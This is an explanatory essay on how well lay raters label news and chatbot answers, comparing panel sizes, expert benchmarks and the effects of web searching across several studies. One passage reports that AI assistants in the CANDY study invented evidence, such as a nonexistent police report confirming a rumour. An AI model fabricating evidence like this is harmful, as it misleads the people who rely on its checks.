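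The *held-out expert score* allows a fair comparison. Several experts rate every article, and the researcher sets aside one expert's ratings. A lay panel's score is the correlation, across articles, between its average rating and that expert's rating. The researcher repeats this with each expert in turn and averages the results. The remaining experts can be scored the same way, singly or as a panel. If single experts score 0.70, a lay panel that also scores 0.70 does as well as one expert.

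*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of comparison into a general method, first called survey equivalence and now called rater equivalence. The method starts with items that many people have rated. For each item, a computer draws a few raters at random, combines their labels, and scores the result against a rater who was not drawn. It averages the scores over up to 200 different draws, then repeats the process with larger panels. Plotting score against panel size gives a power curve. An expert or machine is equivalent to the number of raters at which the curve reaches the expert's or machine's score.

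Resnick and colleagues tested how well votes on the social site Reddit, where an image often gets hundreds or thousands of up or down votes, predicted which of two images a person would prefer. The votes did as well as a panel of 2.39 raters, meaning two raters for 61 per cent of items and three for the rest. This result depends on how the researcher combines the panel's labels. With a cruder method, which treated one rater's label as near certainty, it took 11.41 raters to match Reddit. Combining the raters' labels poorly can therefore make a machine or an expert look better by comparison.

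### Why more raters help, and then stop helping

When a researcher averages ratings, a simple formula gives the shape of the curve. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* traces the underlying model to Hogarth, who in 1978 asked how many experts it was worth consulting when their opinions overlap. Let v be the correlation between one rater and the criterion, here the held-out expert, and let ρ be the correlation between one rater and another. The average of k raters then correlates with the criterion at

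R(k) = v√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

We can see why by scaling every rater's ratings to a variance of 1. Each rater's ratings then have covariance v with the criterion, and so does their average. The variance of the average shrinks to (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, because the raters' individual quirks cancel out. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives the correlation, R(k).

Averaging doesn't cancel the errors that raters share, which are called *correlated errors*. If all the raters believe the same rumour, the average label will reflect it. Because of these errors, R(k) never exceeds v/√ρ, however many raters a developer hires.

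In one invented procedure, raters search for themselves, with v = 0.45 and ρ = 0.35. In another, they all read the same page of evidence, which makes each rater slightly better (v = 0.47) but also makes the raters more alike (ρ = 0.42).

| Raters averaged | Own search | Same page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Ceiling | 0.76 | 0.73 |

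A developer who buys one label per item should choose the shared page, and one who buys sixteen should choose separate searches. If an experiment reported only how individual raters did, the second developer would wrongly choose the shared page. Because of the overlap between raters, a panel of k raters provides as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Sixteen people searching for themselves are therefore equivalent to about 2.6 independent raters, and sixteen people reading the same page to about 2.2.

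Comparing the two procedures by agreement would be misleading here. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the formula for how well two fresh panels of k raters should agree with each other, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single raters. For panels of sixteen, the predicted agreement is 0.90 with separate searches and 0.92 with the shared page. The shared page therefore looks more reliable, even though its labels are further from the expert's.

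Claims that a certain number of lay raters equal one expert are fragile, because a small error in the expert's score can double or triple that number. If one expert predicts another with a score of 0.70, it takes 11 lay raters to equal an expert when they search for themselves and 19 when they share a page. If the expert's score is 0.74, it takes 33 raters who search for themselves, and no number of raters who share a page is enough. The number changes so much because, once there are many raters, adding more barely raises their combined score. Resnick and colleagues met the same problem when they estimated that a program that detects personal attacks was equivalent to 7.63 raters. Their estimate had a wide margin of error, although they had measured the underlying scores quite precisely.

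The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that a researcher averages their ratings. Real panels may vote instead, or include a few very good or very bad raters, so their results will depart from the formula, but their accuracy also levels off as raters are added. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, had 376 people judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, with 20 seconds for each. Individuals were right about 62 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent and every claim equally hard, a majority vote of 101 of them would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. The actual majority vote levelled off at about 70 per cent. Averaging people's stated probabilities did better, at 73 per cent for ten raters, but going from ten to a hundred added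 only two points.

### The same target for everyone

A panel and an expert must be tested against the same benchmark, but some published comparisons have broken this rule. Resnick and colleagues criticise the practice of scoring one source of labels against the combined verdict of many raters, then comparing that score with the correlation between two individuals.

A panel of eight lay raters who search for themselves scores 0.69 against one held-out expert, where another expert would score 0.70. Against the average of three experts, the panel's score rises to 0.77 without any change in its ratings, because the experts' quirks partly cancel in the average. A fourth expert scored against the same average would get 0.78. The panel is therefore slightly behind an expert on either target, and appears ahead only if a researcher wrongly compares its 0.77 against the average with the expert's 0.70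 against a single expert.

The choice of target depends on what the label is for. When the question is a matter of judgement, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against one person at a time and averaging the scores, rather than scoring against the majority. If 60 per cent of people find each post in a set offensive, a program that always answers "offensive" will agree with 60 per cent of individuals, but with the majority of almost every large panel. Scoring against the majority would therefore make the program look nearly perfect.

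When a question has a correct answer, they conclude that no panel of any fixed size is guaranteed to give the score that the truth would give. A panel of three can even rank two contestants in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly. The held-out expert score measures how well raters predict an expert, so it is evidence about the truth only to the extent that the expert is right.

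### When the experts searched too

The main weakness in comparisons of informed and uninformed labels is that the people who make the reference labels usually look things up too. In the 374-article experiment, the journalists whose ratings served as the standard had to search, like the raters in the search condition. Both groups may have typed similar words into the same search engine and read the same top results. If so, the raters who searched would agree with the journalists partly because they shared sources, whether or not those sources were right.

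Errors in the reference labels can distort the comparison. Suppose the labels for 100 claims are right about 90 and wrong about 10. The experts got those 10 wrong because they believed a false story that many websites had copied, and raters who search will find the same story.

| | Right on the 90 | Right on the 10 | True accuracy | Score against reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed raters | 70 | 7 | 77% | 73% |
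| Informed raters | 72 | 1 | 73% | 81% |

On the ten claims the experts got wrong, a rater scores a point by making the same mistake. The uninformed raters did so three times and the informed raters nine times. Research therefore appears to improve accuracy by eight points when it has actually reduced it by four. Resnick and colleagues give a starker example, in which two programs both score 90 per cent against labels that are 90 per cent correct. One program is always right, while the other is right 80 per cent of the time and reproduces every error in the labels.

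If a rater and a journalist both find the regulator's notice and correctly conclude that a dose is wrong, their shared source has helped them find the truth. But the score would be the same if they had both made the same mistake. This is probably a small problem for film release dates and a large one for new political stories.

This bias mostly favours the raters who searched, so a finding that research improves labels, like the one from the 374-article experiment, is more exposed to this objection than a finding that it makes them worse. Aslett and colleagues reported that searching increased belief in false articles, even though professional fact-checkers, who presumably also looked things up, had set the standard. Disagreement among the fact-checkers weakens this result. The researchers repeated the analysis using only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed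 sides, and the effect was in the same direction but in some experiments was no longer statistically significant.

### Standards that do not come from a search

The cleanest remedy is to plant the errors. A researcher takes passages known to be correct, changes a date or a dose in half of them, and asks raters to find the mistakes. The researcher already knows which passages are wrong without searching, so raters cannot agree with the standard merely by reading the same pages. But a planted error usually has a correct original somewhere on the web, and a rater who finds it can compare the two. Chatbots' own errors may have no such original, and a search about a false story can turn up people who support it. Planted errors are therefore likely to make searching look more useful than it would be in ordinary work.

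Another option is to use claims whose truth was settled before the experiment, as Stinson and colleagues did. Their raters gave only uninformed judgements, but a second group could label the same 1,200 claims using a search engine. But general-knowledge claims have the opposite weakness to breaking news. Raters can often find the answer with one search, so the experiment would mainly test whether they bothered to look.

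Resnick and colleagues recommend checking labels against what later turns out to be true, where possible. A biopsy or later surgery can settle whether a scan showed a tumour, and events settle forecasts. Forecasts are especially useful here because no website has the answer yet when the rater searches. Such evidence is slow and expensive to collect, but Resnick and colleagues advise getting it even if only for a sample of the items. A few hundred settled cases would show whether informed raters still do better than uninformed ones when both are judged against actual outcomes.

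If none of this is feasible, a researcher can at least record which pages the raters and the experts read, then repeat the comparison on the items where they had no page in common. If the informed labels keep their advantage on those items, it is hard to attribute to shared sources. A lost advantage is harder to interpret, because the web may also help least on items where people find different pages.

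## Does searching for themselves make raters more accurate?

Two studies published in 2021 reached different conclusions about whether ordinary people can judge news articles as well as professional fact-checkers. In one, groups of laypeople who read only headlines and opening lines seemed to match the professionals. In the other, groups who had the whole article did much worse than the professionals. The professionals in both studies did research, but neither study tested the effect of requiring laypeople to do it too. A third experiment did, and others have since tested whether searching helps people catch a chatbot's mistakes.

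### Lay crowds against fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person rated 20 of 207 articles on seven scales related to accuracy. Facebook had selected the articles, mostly because its systems predicted they were misleading or because many people were sharing them. Half of the raters also saw which website had published each article. Three fact-checkers researched the same articles in detail.

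The fact-checkers often disagreed. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, and all three gave the same verdict on only 49 per cent of articles. The average rating from a politically balanced group of eight laypeople who knew the publisher correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. The correlation for a group of 22 was 0.66, which was significantly higher than 0.62.

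That comparison flatters the crowd. It sets a correlation with the average of three fact-checkers beside a correlation between two individuals, and an average is easier to predict, as the previous section explained. If fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62, a fourth one should correlate with the average of three at about

0.62 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.62) = 0.72.

On this rough estimate, the 22 laypeople scored slightly below one fact-checker, which is still a good score for people who had read a few lines of each article. Allen and colleagues also compared the crowd with single fact-checkers in a supplement, but their main result uses the fact-checkers' average.

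Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) set a harder test in *Moderating with the Mob*. Every day, an automatic rule picked the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one with no clear slant. Laypeople and fact-checkers then judged the articles within 72 hours of publication. Each article had 90 American lay raters and six fact-checkers, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary from CSMaP, the team's research centre at New York University. The researchers grouped the laypeople into many simulated crowds of up to 25.

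*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) reports that a single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8 per cent of the time. Crowds that voted scored below 63 per cent, or below 64 per cent if they included only people who knew a lot about politics. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent for a single fact-checker on the same articles.

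Godel and colleagues point to three differences that might explain why their crowds did worse. One is that their laypeople had the full article. This is unlikely to be the reason, because the extra text should have helped them, as it helped people in *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*.

The age of the articles is a better explanation. Many of the articles Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, so the facts were well established, while Godel and colleagues used articles that were at most three days old.

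The choice of outlets probably mattered too. The Facebook set mixed mainstream and low-quality sites, so a rater could do fairly well by recognising the kind of site a story came from. Naming the publisher raised the crowd's correlation with the fact-checkers by 0.03 to 0.06. When every site is dubious, knowing the site helps much less, and a rater needs evidence about the story itself.

### Telling raters to search

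*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, the 374-article experiment from the previous section, required crowd workers in its search condition to look for that evidence and submit a link to the best corroboration they found. It measured their accuracy against the judgments of four journalists.

Raters who searched for themselves gave ratings closer to the journalists' than raters who did no research or who only reviewed the searchers' links. According to the published abstract of *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, a panel of sixteen or more of the raters who searched predicted a held-out journalist's ratings better than a panel of three other journalists did.

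This standard is lower than it sounds, because journalists disagree with each other. Allen and colleagues mention four journalists whose ratings of the 207 Facebook articles correlated at 0.67 on average. By the same formula as before, the average of three such journalists' ratings would correlate with a fourth's at about 0.76. Averaging sixteen people's ratings also cancels out more individual quirks than averaging three, so a lay panel can exceed 0.76 even if none of its members could do a journalist's job.

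The case for searching is weaker if the aim is only to match one journalist, because searching saved no money. The paper estimates that matching one takes 7.69 raters without research, and eight raters at 50 cents each would cost $4 per article, the same as a panel that does research. The paper gives the cost without research as $5.50, but that pays for eleven raters. Searching saves money only if it cuts the number of raters by a larger factor than it raises the price of each rating.

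Paul Resnick, who led this experiment and the work on rater equivalence, drew a stronger conclusion in the University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023). He said that crowd judgements could stand in for the truth where journalists are too expensive, "but only if you ask the crowdworkers to do some searching". This condition is too strict for a developer who would be content with one journalist's opinion, since about eight raters who hadn't searched were as good. It is better advice for a developer who wants more accuracy, because each additional rater who hasn't searched adds less than the one before.

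Searching also brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.82 without research and 0.88 with it. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of variation in one side's average ratings that the other side's could not predict fell from 33 to 23 per cent. Some of this change may have nothing to do with politics. If searching makes individual raters less erratic, both averages become steadier and correlate more closely, even if each side is as biased as before.

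On political articles, however, searching barely reduced the number of raters needed to match a journalist. One plausible reason is that the biases of liberals and conservatives on the same panel already partly cancel, so reducing those biases does little for the average. It would do more for a developer who buys one label per item, or whose raters mostly lean the same way. A second plausible reason is that fact-checkers agree less about politics, which makes a journalist easier to match without searching and leaves less room for searching to help. In the study by Allen and colleagues, fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest.

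Most of the weaknesses noted in the previous section bias this experiment's results in favour of searching, because the journalists had searched too and raters worked weeks to months after publication. The entry test probably adds to this bias, since more people failed it in the search condition and those who passed may have been unusually capable or patient.

The delay matters less for much of what chatbots produce. A rater checking a chatbot's answer about a film's release date or the causes of a war is in much the same position as someone checking an old article, because other people have had plenty of time to write about the subject.

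### Searching to check a chatbot

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether searching helps people judge chatbot answers. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a public set of questions for testing whether chatbots answer truthfully. For each question, they had chatbots write a correct answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error. They then checked by hand that each answer was as right or wrong as intended.

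The 560 participants each judged nine answers, three of each kind, from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first group saw only the question and answer. The second also saw screenshots of the top three Google results. The third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results. Their search box already contained a query, which they could change.

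| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Supplied results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Seeing search results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers by similar amounts whether or not they had searched for themselves. Only people who searched for themselves also rated correct answers higher. This is good evidence that searching improved their judgement, because people who had only become more suspicious would have rated correct answers lower too. The gap in ratings between correct answers and those with minor errors grew from 0.32 points without search results to 0.74 when people searched for themselves. For major errors, it grew from 0.97 to 1.53.

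The least certain part of the finding is the advantage that raters gained on correct answers by searching for themselves. It was less than a fifth of a point and only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nahar and colleagues could not explain the advantage by the quality of the results, which was the same in both groups. They suggest that people distrust a chatbot that supplies evidence for its own answer, but they did not test this.

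People also missed many errors even after searching. They still rated answers with minor errors 3.42 on average, on the "accurate" side of the scale's midpoint. If a developer split the scale at the midpoint to make yes-or-no labels, the average rating for these wrong answers would count as "accurate".

Raters' confidence is not a reliable guide to the remaining mistakes. Participants rated how sure they were of each judgement, again out of 5. On correct answers, their average confidence rose from 3.91 without search results to 4.32 when they searched for themselves. On answers with minor errors, it was still well above the midpoint after they searched, at 3.73. A developer who discards labels from unsure raters would therefore keep many of the mistaken ones.

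The experiment's conditions also favoured searching. About 91 per cent of the search results contained at least one correct answer, and the researchers had left out questions on politics, religion and other divisive or obscure subjects. Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased belief in false articles, but their studies dealt with recent news, where the conditions were very different.

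The errors were also unusual because the researchers had asked the chatbots to make them. The chatbots were models that are now old: GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The mistakes that remain in today's much stronger models are probably harder to expose with a single search, since many of these models can search the web themselves before they answer.

### Raters who must supply a source

Politicians' statements are harder to check than general-knowledge answers, because many are partly true. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, had about 600 American crowd workers rate 180 of them, two-thirds by American politicians and the rest by Australian ones. Workers had to give the URL of a web page that justified each rating. Ten people rated each statement on each of three scales, with three, six and about a hundred levels.

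Professional fact-checkers had already published a verdict on every statement. To stop workers from copying these verdicts, the researchers built a search engine that excluded the two websites that published them. This precaution is useful when testing raters on claims with known answers, but it is incomplete because other sites may discuss the same verdicts. FactCheck, another fact-checking site, was among the sources that workers cited most.

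The workers agreed with each other very little, scoring only 0.07 to 0.13 after correcting for chance. Yet the average of ten ratings separated true statements from false ones with good accuracy. The formula for agreement between panels, given in the previous section, makes this less surprising. If single raters correlate at only 0.1, two panels of ten should still correlate at

(10 × 0.1) / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.53.

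Raters who disagree after searching may still be useful if there are enough labels to average.

The average ratings were much less accurate for fine distinctions. The workers could not reliably tell statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had marked "false" from those it had marked "pants on fire", its label for the most blatant falsehoods. The results became clear only when the researchers merged PolitiFact's six grades into two or three. Using the most common rating instead of the average tended to make statements look truer than they were.

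These results don't show that searching helped, because the form required every crowd worker to search. The workers cited Wikipedia and YouTube most often, followed by well-known news sites. Most picked one of the first few search results, though many looked further down the page, and nobody cited anything below the tenth result.

They also had little time. The researchers paid $1.50 for eleven statements and a background survey, aiming to pay at least the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That implies about twelve minutes for the whole task, or roughly a minute per statement. More than half of the people who started gave up, and others failed the quality checks, so only 25 to 35 per cent completed the task successfully. As in the fifth experiment by Aslett and colleagues, the labels come from the minority who were willing to do the work.

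### Links, explanations and AI assistants

Many chatbots now cite web pages, so a rater doesn't have to search for sources but still has to read them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people used an AI system to find information. Checking the system's sources made people better at deciding when to rely on its answer, but it did not eliminate *over-reliance*, which means following assistance when it is wrong. The paper also cites evidence that people often don't open such links, so a developer cannot assume that the sources informed a rater's label just because the answer cited them.

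Labels that show how confident a chatbot is may discourage people from checking its answers. In interviews with eight AI users, several saw the labels as a guide to how much checking to do. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so there was no need to do it again. In an experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources had only small effects on what people thought of an answer before they learned whether it was correct. The experiment did not measure whether people searched less, but that user's interpretation is a reason to keep a model's confidence off a labelling form if raters are supposed to check for themselves.

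Searching involves finding evidence and then judging it, and software can help with either. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment in which people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some had only the full document, while others had passages picked out by a keyword-based program or an explanation written by an AI model. Both aids made people faster and left them confident, but the explanations also made them rely more on the AI's answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The study suggests that reading the full document may still give the most accurate results for complicated checks.

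This task produces support labels, because raters judge whether the document backs the answer. Finding a passage in one document is also easier than finding a good source on the web. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer can safely speed up the search for the relevant page, as long as the rater still decides what the page means. A rater who is given an explanation may accept it without reading the page.

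AI help worked better in *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where people judged whether Chinese news claims were true. With help from an AI model, people at each education level studied were faster and more accurate. One likely reason is that the claims came from news and rumours, so the assistant was not defending an answer that an AI had written.

The assistants in that study were unreliable on their own. When the researchers asked one about a rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed twelve people over a land dispute, it replied that a police report confirmed the story, but the police had found that no such case had occurred. Among nearly 4,900 flawed explanations the researchers collected from various models, invented evidence was the most common fault.

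Newer models are much better, but when a rater uses one to check another chatbot's answer, both models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. If so, the rater's model will confirm it. Someone checking a news rumour may not have this problem. Opening a primary source, such as the regulator's notice in the drug example, gives the rater a better chance of catching the mistake.

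## When does searching make labels worse?

In five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, Aslett and colleagues found that Americans who searched for evidence about a false news article were more likely to believe it than those who didn't. By contrast, searching improved people's judgement of chatbot answers and of a mixed set of news articles.

### Five experiments on false news

In the first experiment, a survey company recruited 3,006 people, who each judged three popular articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search. Everyone then marked each article's central claim "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine". Six professional fact-checkers from national news organisations judged the same articles over the same 24 hours, for $10 an article. Their most common verdict became the reference label.

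People in the encouraged group were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false article true. That is a relative increase of 19 per cent, so the share who did so must have risen from about 30 to 36 per cent.

In the second experiment, 1,010 people rated a false article, searched, and rated it again. Belief in the article rose by 7.1 points. Of those who had first called it false, 17.6 per cent switched to "true", while 5.8 per cent of those who had first called it true switched to "false". Searching therefore turned right answers into wrong ones at three times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. People who couldn't decide at first also moved to "true" more often than to "false".

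Belief in false articles rose in the third, fourth and fifth experiments. The third gave the same articles to new people three to five months later. The fourth, in June 2020, used only articles about COVID-19, because reliable outlets were covering the pandemic so heavily that searches might turn up better evidence. In the fifth, people had to search to receive full payment.

The second, third and fourth experiments had no group that rated an article twice without searching, so some of the switching may have come from rating the article again rather than from searching. The first and fifth experiments don't have this problem because they compared separate groups, and they also found that searching increased belief.

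### True news benefits too

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, especially those from low-quality sites. The table shows how much searching changed the chance that a rater called an article true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False articles | True, low-quality site | True, mainstream site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2. Before and after | +7.1 | +8.1 | −2.4 (not significant) |
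| 3. Same articles, months later | +6.6 | +11.5 | No effect |
| 4. COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +8.5 | No effect |
| 5. Compulsory search | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

Someone who distrusts an unfamiliar site may change their mind after finding the same story elsewhere. Searching had less room to increase belief in true articles from mainstream sites, because 65 to 80 per cent of people already believed them without searching.

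For a developer, the gains on true articles can outweigh the losses on false ones. In the first experiment, searching raised belief in true articles by 7.2 points overall, and about 73 per cent of the ratings were of true articles. If a label is wrong whenever it calls a false article true, or fails to call a true article true, searching added about

0.73 × 7.2 − 0.27 × 5.7 = 3.7

right labels per hundred. By the same method, it added nearly seven per hundred in the fifth experiment and made almost no difference in the second. In the first experiment, searching would have reduced overall accuracy only if more than about 56 per cent of the articles had been false. A developer who sends raters a random sample of a chatbot's claims is probably well below that level. One who sends them only the claims that a filter has flagged as doubtful may be above it.

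### Data voids

To find out why searching misled people, Aslett and colleagues examined the top ten Google results that their browser extension had recorded in the fifth experiment. They counted a site as unreliable if it scored below 60 out of 100 from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. Of the people who searched about false articles, 38 per cent saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15 per cent of those who searched about true ones.

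Searching increased belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable sites. It made no difference among people whose results all came from sites scoring above 85 for reliability, so good results seem to have prevented the harm without making people better at rejecting false articles.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the researchers did not assign search results at random. People with poor results tended to have lower digital literacy, for instance, and might have been easier to mislead whatever they saw. NewsGuard also had scores for only about 30 per cent of the pages.

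The researchers explain the pattern by *data voids*, search topics on which few reliable pages exist, so unreliable ones fill the results. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) credits the idea to Golebiewski and boyd. One of the false articles in the fifth experiment shows how a data void can mislead a rater. Its headline warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Reliable outlets write about famine but have little reason to call it "engineered", so a search containing both words is more likely to return sites that make the same claim, and the rater may take their agreement as confirmation. Unreliable sites appeared in 63 per cent of the searches that used both words and in none of those that used "famine" without "engineered".

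Low-quality sites copy stories from one another, so several search results that look like independent support to a rater may all come from one unreliable article. Fact-checkers never examine most false stories, and their verdicts on the rest may appear days or weeks after the story is published.

Some publishers create these conditions on purpose by repeating a distinctive phrase and urging readers to search for it. *Algorithmically Curated Lies* (2024) cites evidence that a network of low-quality websites pushed pro-Kremlin pseudo think tanks higher in Google's results.

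Searches that copied the false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for other searches. Part of the difference arose because Google returned the false article itself, but when that article was excluded the figures were still 57 and 18 per cent.

A rule against pasting headlines would still prevent only some of the bad results. Only about 9 per cent of searches used the exact headline or address, and by these figures they made up roughly a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site. Most of the others came from people who typed something else, perhaps including a phrase such as "engineered famine".

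Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, looked more closely at 765 of these searches. People who correctly rejected a false article made an average of 1.8 searches, and people who believed it made 1.5. The searches of those who rejected it also shared fewer words with the headline, and the overlap shrank as they kept searching. Later searches tended to return better sites.

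This fits the data-void explanation, but suspicion may partly explain it too. Someone who already doubts a story has more reason to try different search terms and keep looking, and would probably have rejected the story anyway.

*Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports experiments with imitation Google pages in which misinformation among the results did not lower people's trust in the accurate ones. According to the paper, banners meant to alert people to poor results may backfire. A developer who adds such a banner to a rating tool should therefore check that raters still trust the reliable pages.

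### When searching corrects a false belief

In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) tested whether searching online reduced belief in a false claim that had circulated widely in Japan. The claim was that more than 20 per cent of people on welfare were Zainichi Koreans, who are long-term Korean residents. Official statistics put the figure at about 1.7 per cent. Participants spent five to ten minutes searching for information about either this claim or, in the comparison group, an unrelated claim about online shopping. Afterwards, 25.6 per cent of those who had searched about the welfare claim believed it, compared with 37.9 per cent of the comparison group.

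Searching reduced belief in the rumour most among people who disliked South Korea, from an estimated 50 to 26 per cent. The researchers had expected these people to seek out pages that confirmed it. In a second experiment, with 2,189 people, the researchers told one group to look for information that was "as agreeable as possible", and belief still fell. Most people said that neutral, factual websites had been the most informative.

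Although fewer people believed the rumour, those who had searched about it felt slightly colder towards Koreans, probably because they had read hostile pages before finding the correct figure. True-or-false labels would not capture this change. If a developer asks the same raters to judge facts and then offensiveness, research for the first task could affect their judgements in the second.

In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, Kessler and Humprecht (2023) showed each of 105 people in Switzerland one of three misleading videos about vaccination. They then searched for as long as they liked, 17 minutes on average. Their rating of the video's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. Many of their searches about vaccination used negative terms, such as side effects or death rates, yet only about 8 per cent of the sites they read contained completely false claims.

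This is weaker evidence than the Japanese experiments. Every participant searched, so their opinion of the video might have fallen because time had passed or because they answered a second questionnaire, rather than because they searched. Most were also vaccinated and had found the videos unconvincing from the start.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Suppose raters score articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, and searching adds one point to every score. Raters would believe false articles more, which is the harm Aslett and colleagues looked for. But the correlation between the raters' scores and a journalist's would not change, because the gaps between the raters' scores would stay the same. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, the 374-article experiment, relied on such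 correlations, so it could not have detected a general rise in belief.

The results of Aslett and colleagues are compatible with both findings. In their first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose by 1.5 and 4.3 points more than belief in false ones, so if anything, raters became slightly better at telling them apart. Both differences could be due to chance. In the three before-and-after experiments, belief in false articles rose more. The 374-article experiment used separate groups, as the first and fifth did, but showed a clearer benefit. The choice of measure can't fully explain this difference.

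The requirement to cite evidence can't explain the difference between the two studies either, because both asked searchers for a link to the best evidence they found. Searching helped even without averaging over a panel. A single rater's scores correlated with a journalist's at 0.46 without research and 0.52 after a search, and averaging widened that gap.

The age of the articles may not explain the difference, though it looks like a better explanation. Waiting three to five months hardly reduced the harm, which was 7.1 points in the second experiment and 6.6 in the third. The 374-article experiment also took 165 of its articles from the same New York University team's daily selection, over almost the same dates as the second experiment. Raters in the 374-article experiment worked in the first half of March 2020, and the third experiment began on 16 March, so the two studies probably shared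 many false articles and used them at nearly the same time.

Searching may have helped less with the New York team's articles than with the rest of the 374, which came from Facebook. The correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings rose from 0.69 without research to 0.81 with it for the political articles from Facebook, but stayed at 0.83 for the New York team's articles.

Waiting years to search may still help. Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write searches about the 17 false articles from the fifth experiment more than two years after publication. They kept only results no newer than the article, yet the sites returned by the first search had an average NewsGuard score of about 95, compared with 83 to 87 for the original searches. The researchers suspect that publishers had removed many false stories and that search engines had demoted others. But they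 also used Bing instead of Google, and the model's searches shared few words with the headlines, so the delay may not be the only reason for the higher scores.

Differences between the raters remain a plausible explanation. In the 374-article experiment, 41 per cent of people assigned to do no research got through the entry stage, compared with 28 per cent of those assigned to search, so the remaining searchers may have been unusually careful. But the fifth experiment by Aslett and colleagues also lost most of its searchers and still found harm, so persistence alone doesn't make searching safe. The 374-article experiment also excluded people who did badly on a short political quiz, and its searchers judged 40 articles each on average, while Aslett and colleagues gave people no more than three. Political knowledge and practice may both help people recognise a bad source.

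The kind of claim probably matters most. The Japanese rumour concerned a number that a government ministry publishes, and the general-knowledge questions used by Nahar and colleagues had answers that appeared in almost every set of results. But a new story from a low-quality site may have no page that directly refutes it. The COVID-19 experiment showed that wide coverage of a topic isn't enough, because hundreds of reliable articles about a pandemic may not mention the one claim a rater needs to check. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching did less harm when fact-checkers mostly agreed that an article was false, which suggests that it does the most harm in the hardest cases.

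The studies differed in how much effort people made as well as in the kind of claim they checked. The Swiss participants made nearly six searches each and looked up both the people in the videos and what they had said. The American participants in the fifth experiment by Aslett and colleagues averaged fewer than two searches. None of these studies varied the kind of claim while holding effort constant, so the Swiss participants may have done better because their claims were easier to check, because they spent longer checking, or both. Raters with a three-minute limit will usually be closer to the Americans' level of effort.

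### Training raters to search better

If poor searching causes some of the harm, instructions might reduce it. Elsweiler and colleagues asked 200 Americans to search about false articles that were one to three days old. Some saw an ordinary results page, and others saw one of four tips above the results:

- use your own words
- read the article's first paragraph before searching
- read all the results before writing a new search
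- make several searches

None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the sites people's searches returned. People told to read all the results did best, with 78 per cent identifying the article as false, compared with 60 per cent of those given no tip. With about 40 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, and the researchers had not planned to test it. The tip has some independent support, because in their simulation the better-rated sites tended to appear lower on the page. The tip may have done little for the many people who searched only once.

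Fuller training has produced modest gains. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults. One group learned *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page to find out what others say about its publisher, and another learned to search for evidence about the claim itself. Both groups became slightly better at telling credible from unreliable information, although some of the effects could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, all the groups had improved, with no clear difference between them.

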